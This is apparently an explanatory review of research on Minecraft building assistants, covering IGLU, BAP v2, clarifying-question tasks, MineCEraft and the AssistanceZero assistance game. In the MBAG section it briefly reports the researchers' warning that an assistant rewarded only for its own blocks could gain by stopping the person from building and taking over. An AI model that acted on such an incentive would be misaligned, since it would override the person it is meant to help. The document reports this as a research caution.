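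Happy Iglu placed a much larger share of the blocks the architect had asked for than FelipeB did (recall), but the share of its placed blocks that were correct was almost the same (precision). Because one network both interpreted the instructions and did the building, it is unclear from the scores whether Happy Iglu understood the instructions better or just got more building done.

FelipeB kept the baseline's rules and movement network but replaced its language model. This raised the commands' BLEU score, which measures their overlap with the correct ones, from 0.3 to 0.95, but the F1 for finished structures rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. The 0.95 is probably too high, because altered copies of training examples had ended up in the data that the team used to check its best model. The gap between the two gains is therefore weak evidence that movement was holding the agent back.

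Chuang also worked on the language stage. The team treated the target grid as a short video, with each horizontal layer as a frame, and used a video-generating model to produce all the blocks at once. The model needed to know which blocks were already standing, but that information was not available during testing, so the agent had to explore and reconstruct it. Kiseleva and colleagues suggest that difficulties with this step may be why the method did worse in the final test than in the team's own tests.

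The organisers disqualified two other entries that had replaced the movement network with a script. The script put the agent in a corner of the zone, so that its position was known, and then built by following programmed steps without using visual input. Like the scripts in BASALT, it avoided the visual problem instead of solving it. It could still have been useful for studying language separately, because it is easier to tell whether a plan was right when the agent builds reliably.

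### Following instructions without a screen

Most research on the original corpus has taken that approach and removed movement and vision altogether. In Builder Action Prediction (BAP), a program reads a game up to some point and predicts which blocks the human builder placed or removed next. It names a cell and an action directly, choosing from 7,623 options (seven actions in each of 1,089 cells).

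In *BAP v2*, Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues (2025) revised the test and compared three programs on it. The first is their neural network from 2020. The second, Nebula, is a version of Meta's language model Llama-3-8B that other researchers trained on the corpus. The third, Llama-CRAFTS, starts from the same Llama model but receives more information and more training data. Both Llama programs receive the conversation and earlier building actions as text, with coordinates for every block, and no images.

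The overall score is again F1, here out of 100. Blocks that a builder places and then removes in the same turn cancel out, so temporary supports for floating blocks don't affect the score. The other scores ignore some kinds of error. "Colour", for instance, checks only whether the program placed or removed the right number of blocks of each colour, and "shape" ignores where the blocks are and which way they face.

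| F1 on the revised test | 2020 network | Nebula | Llama-CRAFTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 27.3 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
| Place or remove | 65.2 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| Colour | 62.4 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| Shape | 36.3 | 59.8 | 62.4 |
| Location | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |

The programs usually choose the colours the architect wants but often put the blocks in the wrong place. In 2021, Hybrid Intelligence's random builder had exploited the fact that colour is easier to get right than location. Location gets harder as the structure grows, because new blocks have to go in the right place relative to the old ones. Llama-CRAFTS scores 80.3 when the building zone is empty but 49.4 when it already contains blocks.

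Nebula's input did not include where the builder was standing, so the model could not reliably interpret "to your left". Jayannavar and colleagues added the builder's position and direction to the text. They also wrote programs that generated about 37,600 simple examples full of spatial instructions, to supplement the 3,709 training examples from human games. Adding the position alone raised the overall score from 47.0 to 47.6, and adding the examples alone raised it to 47.8, but adding both raised it to 52.5. Apparently the model needed the examples to learn how to use the position. Adding a list of the blocks currently standing as well raised the score to 53.0.

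An agent that sees the screen has one advantage over a program given coordinates. Its image is drawn from the builder's point of view, so a block to the builder's left appears on the left. But it would have to work out the exact cells from the image, while the text programs receive them as input. The text programs' scores therefore measure how well they interpret spatial language when given the exact position of everything.

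They are also a poor guide to what current language models can do. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, a larger model from 2023, scored 39.0 on the older version of the test with only examples in its prompt, almost the same as Nebula's 39.2. Much stronger models have come out since. Some newer work also uses different building tests. *MineCEraft* (2026), for example, evaluates language models as construction engineers in Minecraft.

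### Builds that the score misjudges

Part of the apparent difficulty of BAP came from the test itself. Jayannavar and colleagues checked all 1,616 turns in the original test and found 418 in which the conversation didn't make clear what the builder should do next. In one, the architect asked for a rectangle to the right of something, without giving the rectangle's size or colour. The human builder guessed and started building, and the test treated that guess as the only right answer. The researchers removed these turns, along with 43 that contained mistakes they couldn't fix, and corrected 149 others.

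They also made the scoring more lenient for 84 turns in which the building zone was empty and the instruction didn't fix a position. If an architect asks for an orange U on the ground, any orange U of the right size now gets full marks. After these changes, the score of the 2020 network rose from about 21 to 27.3, and that of Nebula, which the researchers retrained, rose from 39.2 to 47.0, although neither program had become any better at following instructions.

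A near miss and a complete failure can still get the same revised score. In one game, the architect wanted a second diagonal line like the first, but in different colours. Llama-CRAFTS built a diagonal in those colours on the wrong side of the first line, while Nebula did nothing. Both got an overall score of 0. Llama-CRAFTS got a shape score of 0.88 out of 1 for this attempt, but shape scores can be misleading too. When an architect asked for a diagonal line of four blocks inside a ring, Nebula scored 0.57 for shape with three disconnected blocks, while Llama-CRAFTS scored 0.22 with a row of four and a stray block in a corner, although it had at least built a line.

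A more basic problem is that IGLU and BAP both compare a build with one stored target. In the original game this was a fair way to judge the finished structure, because the architect's job was to get that exact structure built. It is a less fair way to judge the response to a single instruction, and it would be a poor way to judge most real requests. If someone asks for windows in a wall and the stored target has three, an agent that adds two well-placed windows loses marks even if the person is delighted. More lenient rules about position don't help, because the agent has built a different design.

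A high score is good evidence that an agent understood the instructions, because it is very unlikely to reproduce a complicated structure by accident. A low score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have misunderstood the instructions, understood them but built badly, or built something else the architect would have accepted.

Jayannavar and colleagues considered asking people to judge the builds but decided against it, partly because judges would often struggle to say which of two wrong builds was better. The architect can judge better than an outsider because the architect knows what the instruction was supposed to mean. Kiseleva and colleagues proposed in 2021 to pair agents with real players and have the players rate them. However, the people who judged the 2021 finalists watched videos of agents following recorded instructions.

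## When instructions are incomplete and the agent may ask

Human builders often asked questions in the two-person game that IGLU grew out of. In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022) sorted the 4,904 messages that builders sent across all 509 games. In 1,166 of them, or more than two per game, the builder asked what to build, for example "What color?" or "What's next?". In another 1,021, the builder wanted to check that something they had already done was right.

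Shi and colleagues then trained a program to decide, at each point in a game, whether to build, ask for clarification or say something else. It received the conversation and the block grid, not the screen image. The program chose to ask at 64% of the points where the human builder had asked, and built without asking at 22% of them. It also chose to ask at 4% of the points where the human had built. Because people built far more often than they asked, that 4% comes to about 70 questions, compared with 104 at points where the human had also asked. The program's overall accuracy was 80%, while always building would have scored 75%.

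These figures measure agreement with the human builders, who may not have asked at the best times. Some builders may have guessed wrong instead of asking, and others may have asked when they could have worked out the answer themselves.

In IGLU's 2022 track on clarifying questions, programs had to decide whether an instruction was clear enough to act on and, if it wasn't, choose a question. They did not have to build anything.

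### Where the unclear instructions came from

For *Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding*, Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) gathered their data from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One worker added to a half-finished structure and wrote an instruction for repeating the changes. A second worker then had to follow the instruction or, if it was unclear, mark it as unclear and write a question.

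After removing poor submissions, the researchers had 8,136 instructions. The second workers had marked 1,056 of these (13%) as unclear, and the data contain one question for each. The researchers set aside 1,293 instructions for testing, 164 of them unclear. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes the full release, which adds 126 questions from longer games in which workers took turns as architect and builder, for a total of 1,182 questions.

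Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*, found that most questions were about colour, position or direction, the number of blocks, or which existing blocks to change. Three examples show what an instruction can leave out:

- **Colour.** "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally." The second worker asked, "Which color blocks?"
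- **Position.** "break three blue blocks and place two green ones." The worker asked where to put the green blocks, but not which blue blocks to break, perhaps because there were only three.
- **Orientation.** An instruction asked for a purple rectangle as wide and high as a blue shape. The worker replied that it wasn't clear which side to build it on.

A program can detect some gaps in instructions only if it knows what has already been built. One instruction asked for the removal of "the 3 stacked red blocks" on the east side, which seems clear, but the stack had four red blocks.

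Workers also disagreed about which instructions were unclear. Three people's judgements of 100 randomly chosen instructions showed only "fair" agreement, which usually means a score of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If an instruction doesn't mention a colour, one person may match the neighbouring blocks while another stops to ask. Labelling an instruction clear or unclear therefore records only whether one worker felt able to go ahead. The procedure ended once a worker asked a question, and the first worker didn't answer it, so the data can't show whether an answer would have led to a better build.

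### Scoring when to ask and what to ask

Since 87% of the instructions were clear, a program that never asked questions would be right 87% of the time. The organisers therefore calculated F1 separately for the clear and the unclear instructions and averaged the two.

Suppose 13 out of 100 instructions are unclear. A program flags 14 as unclear, 8 of them correctly, so it misses 5 and raises 6 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.59 for the unclear instructions and 0.94 for the clear ones, for an average of 0.76. A program that never asks gets 0 and 0.93, for an average of 0.47.

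For the second task, the program ranked a pool of worker-written questions for each unclear instruction. The correct question was the one the worker had asked about that instruction. The program scored 1 divided by that question's rank, or 0 if it was not in the top 20. The average of these scores is called the mean reciprocal rank. For example, if the correct questions for three instructions rank first, second and fifth, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the average is 0.57.

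The baseline for the first task was BERT, a language model that the organisers trained further on the labelled instructions. For the second they used BM25, a standard search formula that favours texts sharing words, especially rare ones, with the query. Kiseleva and colleagues give the results:

| Team | When to ask (average F1) | What to ask (mean reciprocal rank) |
|---|---|---|
| craftsmanfly | 0.751 | 0.596 |
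| try1try | 0.766 | 0.592 |
| FelipeB | 0.761 | 0.550 |
| Baseline | 0.732 | 0.341 |

The team craftsmanfly won despite having the lowest F1 of the three because the organisers grouped F1 scores into bands and used the second task to rank the teams within each band. One band ran from 0.75 to 0.85, so a team above 0.75 gained nothing from a better F1 unless it reached 0.85. This may be partly why so many teams stopped just above 0.75. The leaderboard in *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions* (Shi, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) shows seven teams between 0.751 and 0.766. Disagreement among the workers probably also limited the scores, since a program can't reliably predict a label that another worker would have assigned differently.

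The winners improved much more on choosing a question, but the ranking score is hard to interpret. Shi, Ramos and colleagues, who entered the contest, got their best ranking score, 0.388, by adding a simple rule to a classic search formula. The rule ranked questions that shared no words with the instruction by length, shortest first, because short questions tend to fit more situations. The best neural ranking method for which they give a score reached 0.306. The rule can move "Which color blocks?" up the list without checking whether the instruction already gives the colour.

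The score can also be too harsh. Only one question counts as correct for each instruction, so a program loses marks for ranking a differently worded question about the same missing detail above it. The organisers had programs rank questions rather than write them partly because an instruction can have several good questions, but that problem remains when only one counts as correct.

### Live games in which the agents could not ask

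Mohanty and colleagues report in *IDAT* that the contest for building agents included an evaluation with people. Each participant joined a Minecraft server as the architect, typed an instruction, watched the agent carry it out, and then typed another. They played the same task with two agents, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one.

The researchers collected 45 of these comparisons. Participants preferred Happy Iglu, the winner of the building track, to the organisers' baseline in 7 out of 13 cases and to the runner-up, FelipeB, in 10 out of 17. They preferred the baseline to FelipeB in 9 out of 15, although FelipeB had the higher automatic score. Mohanty and colleagues see some agreement between people's preferences and the automatic scores, but there are too few comparisons to establish it. If participants had chosen at random, 17 comparisons would produce a split at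 least as uneven as 10 to 7 about 63% of the time.

According to the written comments, none of the agents completed the tasks or met participants' expectations. The agents tended to follow part of the first few instructions, then acted at random or stopped responding. One agent built the three blue blocks a participant wanted, but facing the wrong way. When the participant asked for a correction, the agent started building and destroying blocks at random.

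A question about direction might have prevented that mistake. But on their turns, these agents only built, so the evaluation can't show whether people would have welcomed questions. Asking also helps only if the agent can use the reply, and these agents often failed to follow even simple corrections.

### Help from a simulated architect

One way to teach a builder to use replies is to include them in its training data. Jayannavar and colleagues did this in some of the dialogues they generated for BAP v2, the test of predicting a builder's next actions. Occasionally the simulated architect leaves out a detail such as the colour, the simulated builder asks for it, and the architect answers. The script determines when the builder asks, so a model trained to predict the building actions doesn't have to decide when to ask.

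In *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents*, Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023) tested how well a builder could use help and ask for it. The builder was BART, a small language model that received the dialogue and a text description of the blocks, such as "2 left 1 up 3 higher", and output the positions of new blocks. It received no images and did not have to move around.

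The researchers added one sentence of help to the instruction. They tried four kinds:

- the region where a block should go
- the number of blocks to place
- the direction in which to move the blocks after a first attempt
- the number of blocks that were wrong in a first attempt

Software, rather than a person, gave this help by filling in prepared sentences using the correct answer. In a second version, another model predicted the help from the dialogue and the blocks, without seeing the answer. The reward in the table is IGLU's measure of overlap with the target. The average instruction called for 3.4 blocks.

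| Help | Reward with correct help | Reward with predicted help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | – |
| Region | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Number of blocks | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Direction to move | 1.66 | 1.74 |
| Number of wrong blocks | 1.46 | 1.67 |
| Correct help only when the agent asks | 1.29 | – |

Correct help raised the reward in every case, by 5% to 32%. Mehta and colleagues put the gain from knowing the number of wrong blocks at about 25%, but their scores give a gain of 16%. Two kinds of help, the number of blocks and the number of wrong blocks, also increased the average distance from the target.

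The predicted help makes the gains harder to explain. The model that predicted the direction was right only 30% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. Yet its advice led to a higher reward than always-correct advice. Mehta and colleagues suggest that wrong advice did little harm because the first attempt was usually wrong anyway, and that correct advice sometimes confused the builder. Whatever the reason, a higher reward after help is not clear evidence that the builder learned something about the goal.

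To decide when to ask, the agent gave itself each kind of predicted help. If one changed the number of blocks it placed by more than a set amount, the agent treated this as a sign of confusion and asked about that point, and the simulated architect gave the correct answer. This raised the average reward only from 1.26 to 1.29, and the average distance got slightly worse. Given the 1,238 test examples and the spread of the results, each average is uncertain by about 0.04, so the gain could easily be noise. Some kinds of help did improve the builder's results, but this method of deciding when to ask provided almost none of that benefit.

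### When any reasonable choice will do

BART is weak by current standards. *MineCEraft*, from August 2026, tests much stronger models on 723 building instructions that deliberately leave details open, such as "Build an arch bridge." Programs check each result against rules about material, shape, size, physical plausibility and sometimes the order of construction, instead of comparing it with one target structure.

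GPT-5 mini passed all the pass-or-fail checks on 39.6% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro on 38.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 26.6% and a small Llama 4 model on 0.4%. Two construction engineers who also played Minecraft solved about 90% of a sample of 25 tasks. The models wrote commands and code and received no images, so these results don't measure how well they would build from images of the game. Newer models are stronger than these four.

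The models couldn't ask for the missing details because their standing instructions told them not to ask questions and to start building immediately. This was probably not the main reason they failed, because the tests accept any bridge that meets the rules, whatever its length. GPT-5 mini usually used the right blocks but often couldn't arrange them into what the instruction described, passing 93% of the checks on material but only 53% of those on shape.

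In IGLU, by contrast, the missing details have right answers. The worker who wrote "place four blocks" had used a particular colour, and any other colour was wrong. A person who asks for a bridge may have an exact length in mind or may be happy with anything that crosses the river, and the request can be worded the same way in both cases. An assistant that asks about every open detail would annoy someone who is happy with any bridge, while one that never asks would often disappoint someone who wants a specific length.

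### What a question costs

Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much work a wrong guess would cause. If an answer would settle the matter, a simple rule is to ask when

cost of the question < probability of a wrong guess × cost of correcting it

Suppose an architect asks for four blocks without giving a colour. A wrong guess means breaking four blocks and placing four new ones, which is eight extra actions. If all six colours are equally likely, the guess will be wrong five times out of six, so guessing adds 6.7 actions on average. If answering a question takes as much effort as two actions, the agent should ask.

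Now suppose the rest of the wall is blue, so blue is 90% likely. For four blocks, guessing adds 0.8 actions on average, and the agent should go ahead. For 20 blocks, it adds 4, and the agent should ask, even though the instruction is just as clear. Labeling instructions only as "clear" or "unclear" can't capture this difference.

The agent could also place one blue block and check. If the colour is wrong, correcting it takes two actions instead of eight. Human builders asked for feedback on their work almost as often as they asked what to build, perhaps for a similar reason. Checking early matters more when later instructions refer to the new blocks, because a mistake can then spread to the rest of the structure.

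The same reasoning shows why a good F1 score doesn't establish that asking is worthwhile. The program in the earlier example asked 14 questions, 8 of them about unclear instructions. Even if each of those 8 saved the average effort that a guess adds, and the other 6 saved none, asking would reduce total effort only if a question took less than 8/14, or 57%, of that average. The program's F1 would be the same whether the missing details affected one block or twenty.

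None of these studies measured that trade-off in live play. The clarifying-question track compared programs' output with workers' labels, and Shi, Feng and Lipani compared theirs with what past builders had done. Mehta and colleagues measured how answers affected the build, but the answers came from a simulated architect and the score did not penalize asking. The *IDAT* evaluation used real people, but its agents sent no messages. Its server already passes chat between the person and the agent, so researchers could use it to pair people with two versions of one builder, only one of which may ask questions. They could then compare how long people take to get what they want, including time spent answering questions.

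## Training an assistant in simulation to help with a hidden house plan

The assistant in MBAG cannot ask questions and receives no instructions, so it can infer the house its partner wants only from what the partner does. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it in simulation, with a model of human behavior in place of the person who knows the plan.

### The building game

At every step a player can wait, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block or place one. Breaking requires choosing one of the grid's 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and placing requires choosing a cell and one of ten block types, so Laidlaw and colleagues count more than 20,000 possible actions. Nearly half of these seem to be ways of handing a block to the other player, which matters only in a version of the game where players have to gather materials. The researchers used the version with unlimited blocks, which is harder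 for an assistant because it can't help just by fetching materials. Most of the 20,000 actions are unavailable at any given moment, because players can reach only nearby cells and the software rules out impossible actions such as breaking air.

At the start of each episode, the software picks a plan at random from the *CraftAssist* houses. The researchers kept separate houses for training and testing, so every test house is new to the assistant. There are about 10^400 possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging out a foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know much more for others, such as adding the final decorations.

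The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), which is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current world s into the plan θ. If the players' actions change the world from s to s′, both players earn

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

This is why a correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes, but its explanation matches the version here.)

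Suppose an empty cell should contain oak. Placing oak reduces the distance by one and earns a reward of 1, while placing stone increases the distance by one and earns −1, because someone must then break the stone before placing the oak. Whoever breaks the stone earns a reward of 1. In an appendix, Laidlaw and colleagues give the reward for placing a block of the wrong type as 0, but it is −1 under their definition. The value is also −1 in folder names in the documentation for their code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*.

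Without discounting, the points in an episode add up to the two players' total progress towards the plan, regardless of who made it or how much effort the person spent. Helping earns the assistant more reward because more of the house gets built before the episode ends, after at most 1,500 steps, and because early progress is worth more. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, a point is worth about half as much if it comes 14 steps later, and less than 1% as much if it comes 100 steps later. The assistant therefore has little reason to seek information that will only help much later in the build.

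The assistant's network receives the block grid, including the record of who last changed each cell, along with the players' positions and inventories and the time since the episode began, rather than an image of the game. It combines the information in each cell with that of its neighbours, much as an image-recognition network does with pixels, and a memory component at each cell carries information from one step to the next. MBAG runs about 100 times faster than Minecraft, so the assistant could train far more than it could have in the real game.

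### Why the standard method built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The assistant plays many episodes, and PPO makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than expected. An assistant trained this way easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but contributed nothing when the plan was hidden.

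The rewards were too noisy for PPO to learn from. If an assistant is 60% sure that a certain block belongs in a certain cell, placing it earns +1 point with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.2. It would take roughly 100 attempts for that average gain to stand out from chance. Since the assistant and the person share the reward, the total that follows the assistant's action also includes whatever the person gains or loses over the next steps. If the person's part has a standard deviation of 3 points, the assistant would need about 1,000 attempts.

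Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so placing and breaking blocks usually lost points. As a result, the assistant learned to build little or nothing.

The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own placements and removals, and no longer for the person's. They warn that this could be dangerous. A house needs a limited number of blocks, so every correct block the person places leaves one fewer for the assistant to earn reward from. An assistant trained this way could gain by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself. Under the shared reward, it would gain nothing by taking over work the person was about to do.

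Early in training, whenever the assistant placed a block in a cell that belonged to the house, the training software also showed it which block type the plan had there. With both changes and no memory, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house.

That was the best of 21 combinations of settings. In several others, the assistant left the house further from the plan than if it had done nothing. Some combinations also trained the network to predict the whole plan as a side task. Adding this task to the best combination reduced the assistant's share of the house from 7.2% to 2.8%. Apparently, learning to predict the plan doesn't help much unless the assistant is made to use the prediction when it chooses an action.

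### Searching ahead with a hidden plan

AssistanceZero, the researchers' method, learns to predict the plan and uses the prediction to choose actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates many continuations and averages their results. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it is given the rules, which determine who has won. In MBAG, however, the next state of the world also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden plan.

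The network therefore has four outputs, or heads, all based on the history of the episode so far:

- The policy head suggests how promising each of the assistant's actions is.
- The value head estimates the total discounted reward still to come.
- The goal head predicts which type of block the plan has in each cell.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

AlphaZero has the first two. The other two replace the information that is missing in MBAG. To choose an action, AssistanceZero repeats these steps:

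1. It selects an action for the assistant, favouring those that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has hardly tried.
2. It draws an action for the person at random from the human-action head's probabilities.
3. It works out what the world would look like after both actions, and estimates the reward from the goal head's predictions.
4. It continues in the same way until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before. The value head then estimates the rest of the reward, and the search updates the average for every action along the way.

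In the first step, the search picks the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and π(a) is the policy head's probability for a. N is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, and n(a) is how many of them tried a. Suppose there have been 16 simulations. Placing a plank has a Q of 0.6, a policy probability of 0.5 and 9 tries, so its score is 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/10, or 0.8. Breaking dirt has a Q of 0.5, a policy probability of 0.4 and 3 tries, so its score is 0.5 + 0.4 × 4/4, or 0.9. The search breaks the dirt next, although placing the plank has had a better average result so far.

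AssistanceZero ran 100 simulations for each action in training and 20 in tests. Twenty is about as many as an older gaming graphics card can run while somebody plays. These are too few to cover thousands of possible actions, so the search first chooses a kind of action, such as placing a block, and then the cell and the block type. The assistant is most likely to take the actions that the search tried most often.

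### A separate prediction for every block

To estimate a reward without knowing the plan, AssistanceZero averages over all possible plans:

estimated reward = Σ_θ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × p(θ | history)

The sum has about 10^400 terms, far too many to add up. But placing or breaking a block changes only one cell, and the points for it depend only on what the plan has in that cell. All plans with oak in that cell give the same points, so the assistant needs only their combined probability. The goal head provides ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 cells, or 11,000 in total.

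Suppose the goal head gives an empty cell a 70% chance of being oak in the plan, 20% of being stone and 10% of being air. Placing oak is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4 points on average, and placing stone is worth 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. In general, placing a block gains points on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

These separate predictions cannot represent how cells depend on each other. Suppose a wall in the plan is equally likely to have a fourth row of ten blocks or no fourth row. The goal head should give each of those ten cells a 50% chance of containing a block, but it should give the same numbers if the designer had tossed a coin for each cell. The average value of placing one block is the same in both cases, so separate predictions are enough for MBAG's reward.

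The goal head's numbers would not be enough if the game also paid a bonus for finishing a row that belongs in the plan. Building all ten blocks would have a 50% chance of winning the bonus in the first case and about a 0.1% chance in the second, but the assistant can't tell from those numbers which case it is in. The same problem would arise with any reward that depends on several blocks together, such as one for a symmetrical house.

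The two cases also differ in what the assistant can learn from a correction. If the person breaks one block in the row, the assistant can infer in the first case that the other nine are unwanted too, but in the second case it learns nothing about them. AssistanceZero can handle this difference because it makes new predictions after every action. A network trained on many houses can learn that rows tend to be complete or absent, and so lower all ten probabilities when one block is broken. AssistanceZero also makes new predictions within each simulation, after sampling an action for the person, so its search can in principle find that it is better to wait and see whether the person breaks a block.

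AssistanceZero estimates the person's points using the goal head's prediction from after the person acts. Suppose the goal head gives oak a 30% chance in some cell, and the person then places oak there. People mostly place blocks where the plan has them, so the probability might rise to 95%. The action would be worth −0.4 points under the old prediction, making it look like a mistake, but +0.9 under the new one. AssistanceZero estimates the assistant's own points using the prediction from before the person acts. The assistant doesn't know the plan, so its actions reveal nothing about it, and the earlier prediction doesn't depend on which human action the simulation happened to draw.

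### The five-part loss

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. AssistanceZero's loss adds up five parts, averaged over the steps of the recorded episodes:

| Part of the loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Difference between the policy head's probabilities and the search's choices | 1 |
| Value | Squared error in predicting the discounted reward that followed | 0.01 |
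| Goal | −log of the probability given to the true plan | 3 |
| Change in goal prediction | Difference between the current prediction and the one made when the step was recorded | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | −log of the probability given to the person's actual action | 1 |

The goal and human-action parts work the same way. If the network gave the correct block in a cell a probability of 0.9, that cell adds about 0.1 to the goal part before weighting, but if the probability was only 0.1, it adds 2.3. A confident wrong answer therefore adds much more than an uncertain one, which pushes the network toward realistic probabilities.

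The goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added the fourth part, which penalizes it for moving far from its earlier predictions.

The goal part requires the true plan of every training house, which MBAG stores. At each step of an episode, the goal part gives the network the correct answer for every cell, including cells nobody has touched yet. PPO, by contrast, had to learn about the plan mostly from points won and lost.

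In each of 500 training rounds, the software ran 256 games at once for 64 steps each, then used the results to update the network. This comes to about 8.2 million steps, or roughly 5,500 episodes of the maximum length.

### Results with simulated partners

The table shows average results on test houses. The first human model only imitates recorded builders, while the stronger one also plans. "Actions" is the number of blocks that the human model placed or broke.

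| Human model | Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| First | Best PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| First | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| First | AssistanceZero, no search in tests | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |
| Stronger | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Stronger | Pretrained imitator | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
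| Stronger | Fine-tuned imitator | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Stronger | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the partner's work by 21% with the first human model and by 27% with the stronger one. With the first model, it also left more of the house finished. The assistant's share is net of its mistakes.

Search helped AssistanceZero during training, when the policy head learned to imitate the search's choices. Turning search off in tests made no difference to performance, so extra computation before each move does not explain why AssistanceZero beat PPO. The assistant is also easier to run without search, and according to *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, people without a suitable graphics card can let it act directly from the policy head.

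The two assistants were less evenly matched in the computing power used to train them. The final PPO settings amount to about 4.9 million steps of practice, compared with AssistanceZero's 8.2 million, and PPO ran no simulations between steps. PPO often needs much more practice; the network that moved the agent in IGLU's 2022 baseline, for example, trained for a billion steps. Longer training might have improved the PPO assistant, although Laidlaw and colleagues report that it had settled into building very little.

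Memory was essential to AssistanceZero. In a separate set of tests, the full assistant's contribution was 25.2% of the house, compared with −0.6% for a version without memory. The human model needed 154 actions when helped by the full assistant and 192 when the assistant had no memory. A single snapshot of the grid shows who last changed each cell, but not the order in which the person worked, or whether they stood beside a doubtful block for a long time and left it alone.

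Removing the penalty on changes in the goal prediction lowered the assistant's share from 25.2% to 18.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the evidence that the penalty helps is weaker than the evidence that memory helps.

The experiments did not include a version of AssistanceZero that keeps the goal head but replaces the search with a simple rule, such as placing any block within reach that is more than 50% likely to be right. The results therefore don't show how much of AssistanceZero's advantage comes from planning ahead and how much from predicting the house plan and acting on that prediction.

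### Was the comparison with imitation fair?

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the two imitators in the table to resemble common ways of training AI assistants. The pretrained one is like code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot, which predict what a programmer will type next. To train it, the researchers had a human model build houses in 10,000 simulated episodes, removed the plans from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. In the tests, they made it favour its most confident predictions. They made the fine-tuned imitator by training this network further on recordings of an experienced player who helped other people build but could not see the plan. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model to copy good answers written by people.

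The imitators may have helped so little partly because they predicted the person's next action rather than what the person wanted built. Suppose an assistant is certain that 20 more blocks belong in a wall, but has no idea which one the person will place next. If it predicts the next action accurately, it will give each block a probability of at most 5%. If moving left has a probability of 20%, an imitator that favours the most likely action will usually move left. An assistant that predicts the plan can place any of the 20 blocks and earn a point.

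The fine-tuned imitator had only nine episodes of expert help to learn from. To tune it, the researchers trained it with 540 combinations of settings, tested each in 100 episodes, and retested the best 20 in 1,000 episodes each. But tuning can't make up for situations missing from the nine recordings, and an imitator with hundreds of expert episodes might have done much better.

AssistanceZero used no more recordings of people than the imitators did. Its human model came from the same 18 episodes, nine of people building alone and nine of people building with the expert. AssistanceZero got more out of them because the human model could then act as its partner in thousands of new games. But AssistanceZero also needed the plans of the training houses and a reward that measured exactly what the tests measured, which the imitators never trained on.

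The tests also favoured AssistanceZero because it had trained with the same human model that played the person. The researchers had tuned the fine-tuned imitator with a different human model. A study with real people is a fairer test because neither assistant had trained with them.

The biggest omission is a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an assistant learns to produce what human judges prefer. The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but the fine-tuned imitator represents only its first stage. Laidlaw and colleagues give three reasons for this:

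- Developers usually apply RLHF to a single agent, and MBAG has a second player.
- With language models, judges usually compare two versions of one message. The equivalent in MBAG would be to compare two single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements. It is hard to say whether going left was more helpful than going up.
- In language models, supervised fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as full RLHF.

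The second reason is a good argument against judging single actions, but people could have compared longer stretches of play. In the 2022 BASALT contest, KAIROS trained a reward model on people's choices between videos of its agent. A similar test in MBAG would have been expensive, and judges might have overlooked small mistakes in the house. But assistance games are supposed to avoid that weakness, so the test would have been informative. The experiment shows that AssistanceZero beats imitation with little expert data, but it doesn't test the claim that assistance games give an assistant less reason to deceive people than RLHF does.

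### Later work, and inferring a goal from a picture

In September 2025 the company Gensyn released BlockAssist, an open-source Minecraft assistant that follows AssistanceZero's design. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the software records each episode a user completes and trains an updated assistant on it. The announcement includes no measurements of how much the assistant helps or whether it improves.

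AssistanceZero performs well in practice, according to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, but it has no guarantee that the assistant it finds is close to the best possible one. They prove that, in a simpler game of their own, two players can efficiently learn to earn about 63% of the best possible reward in the long run. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

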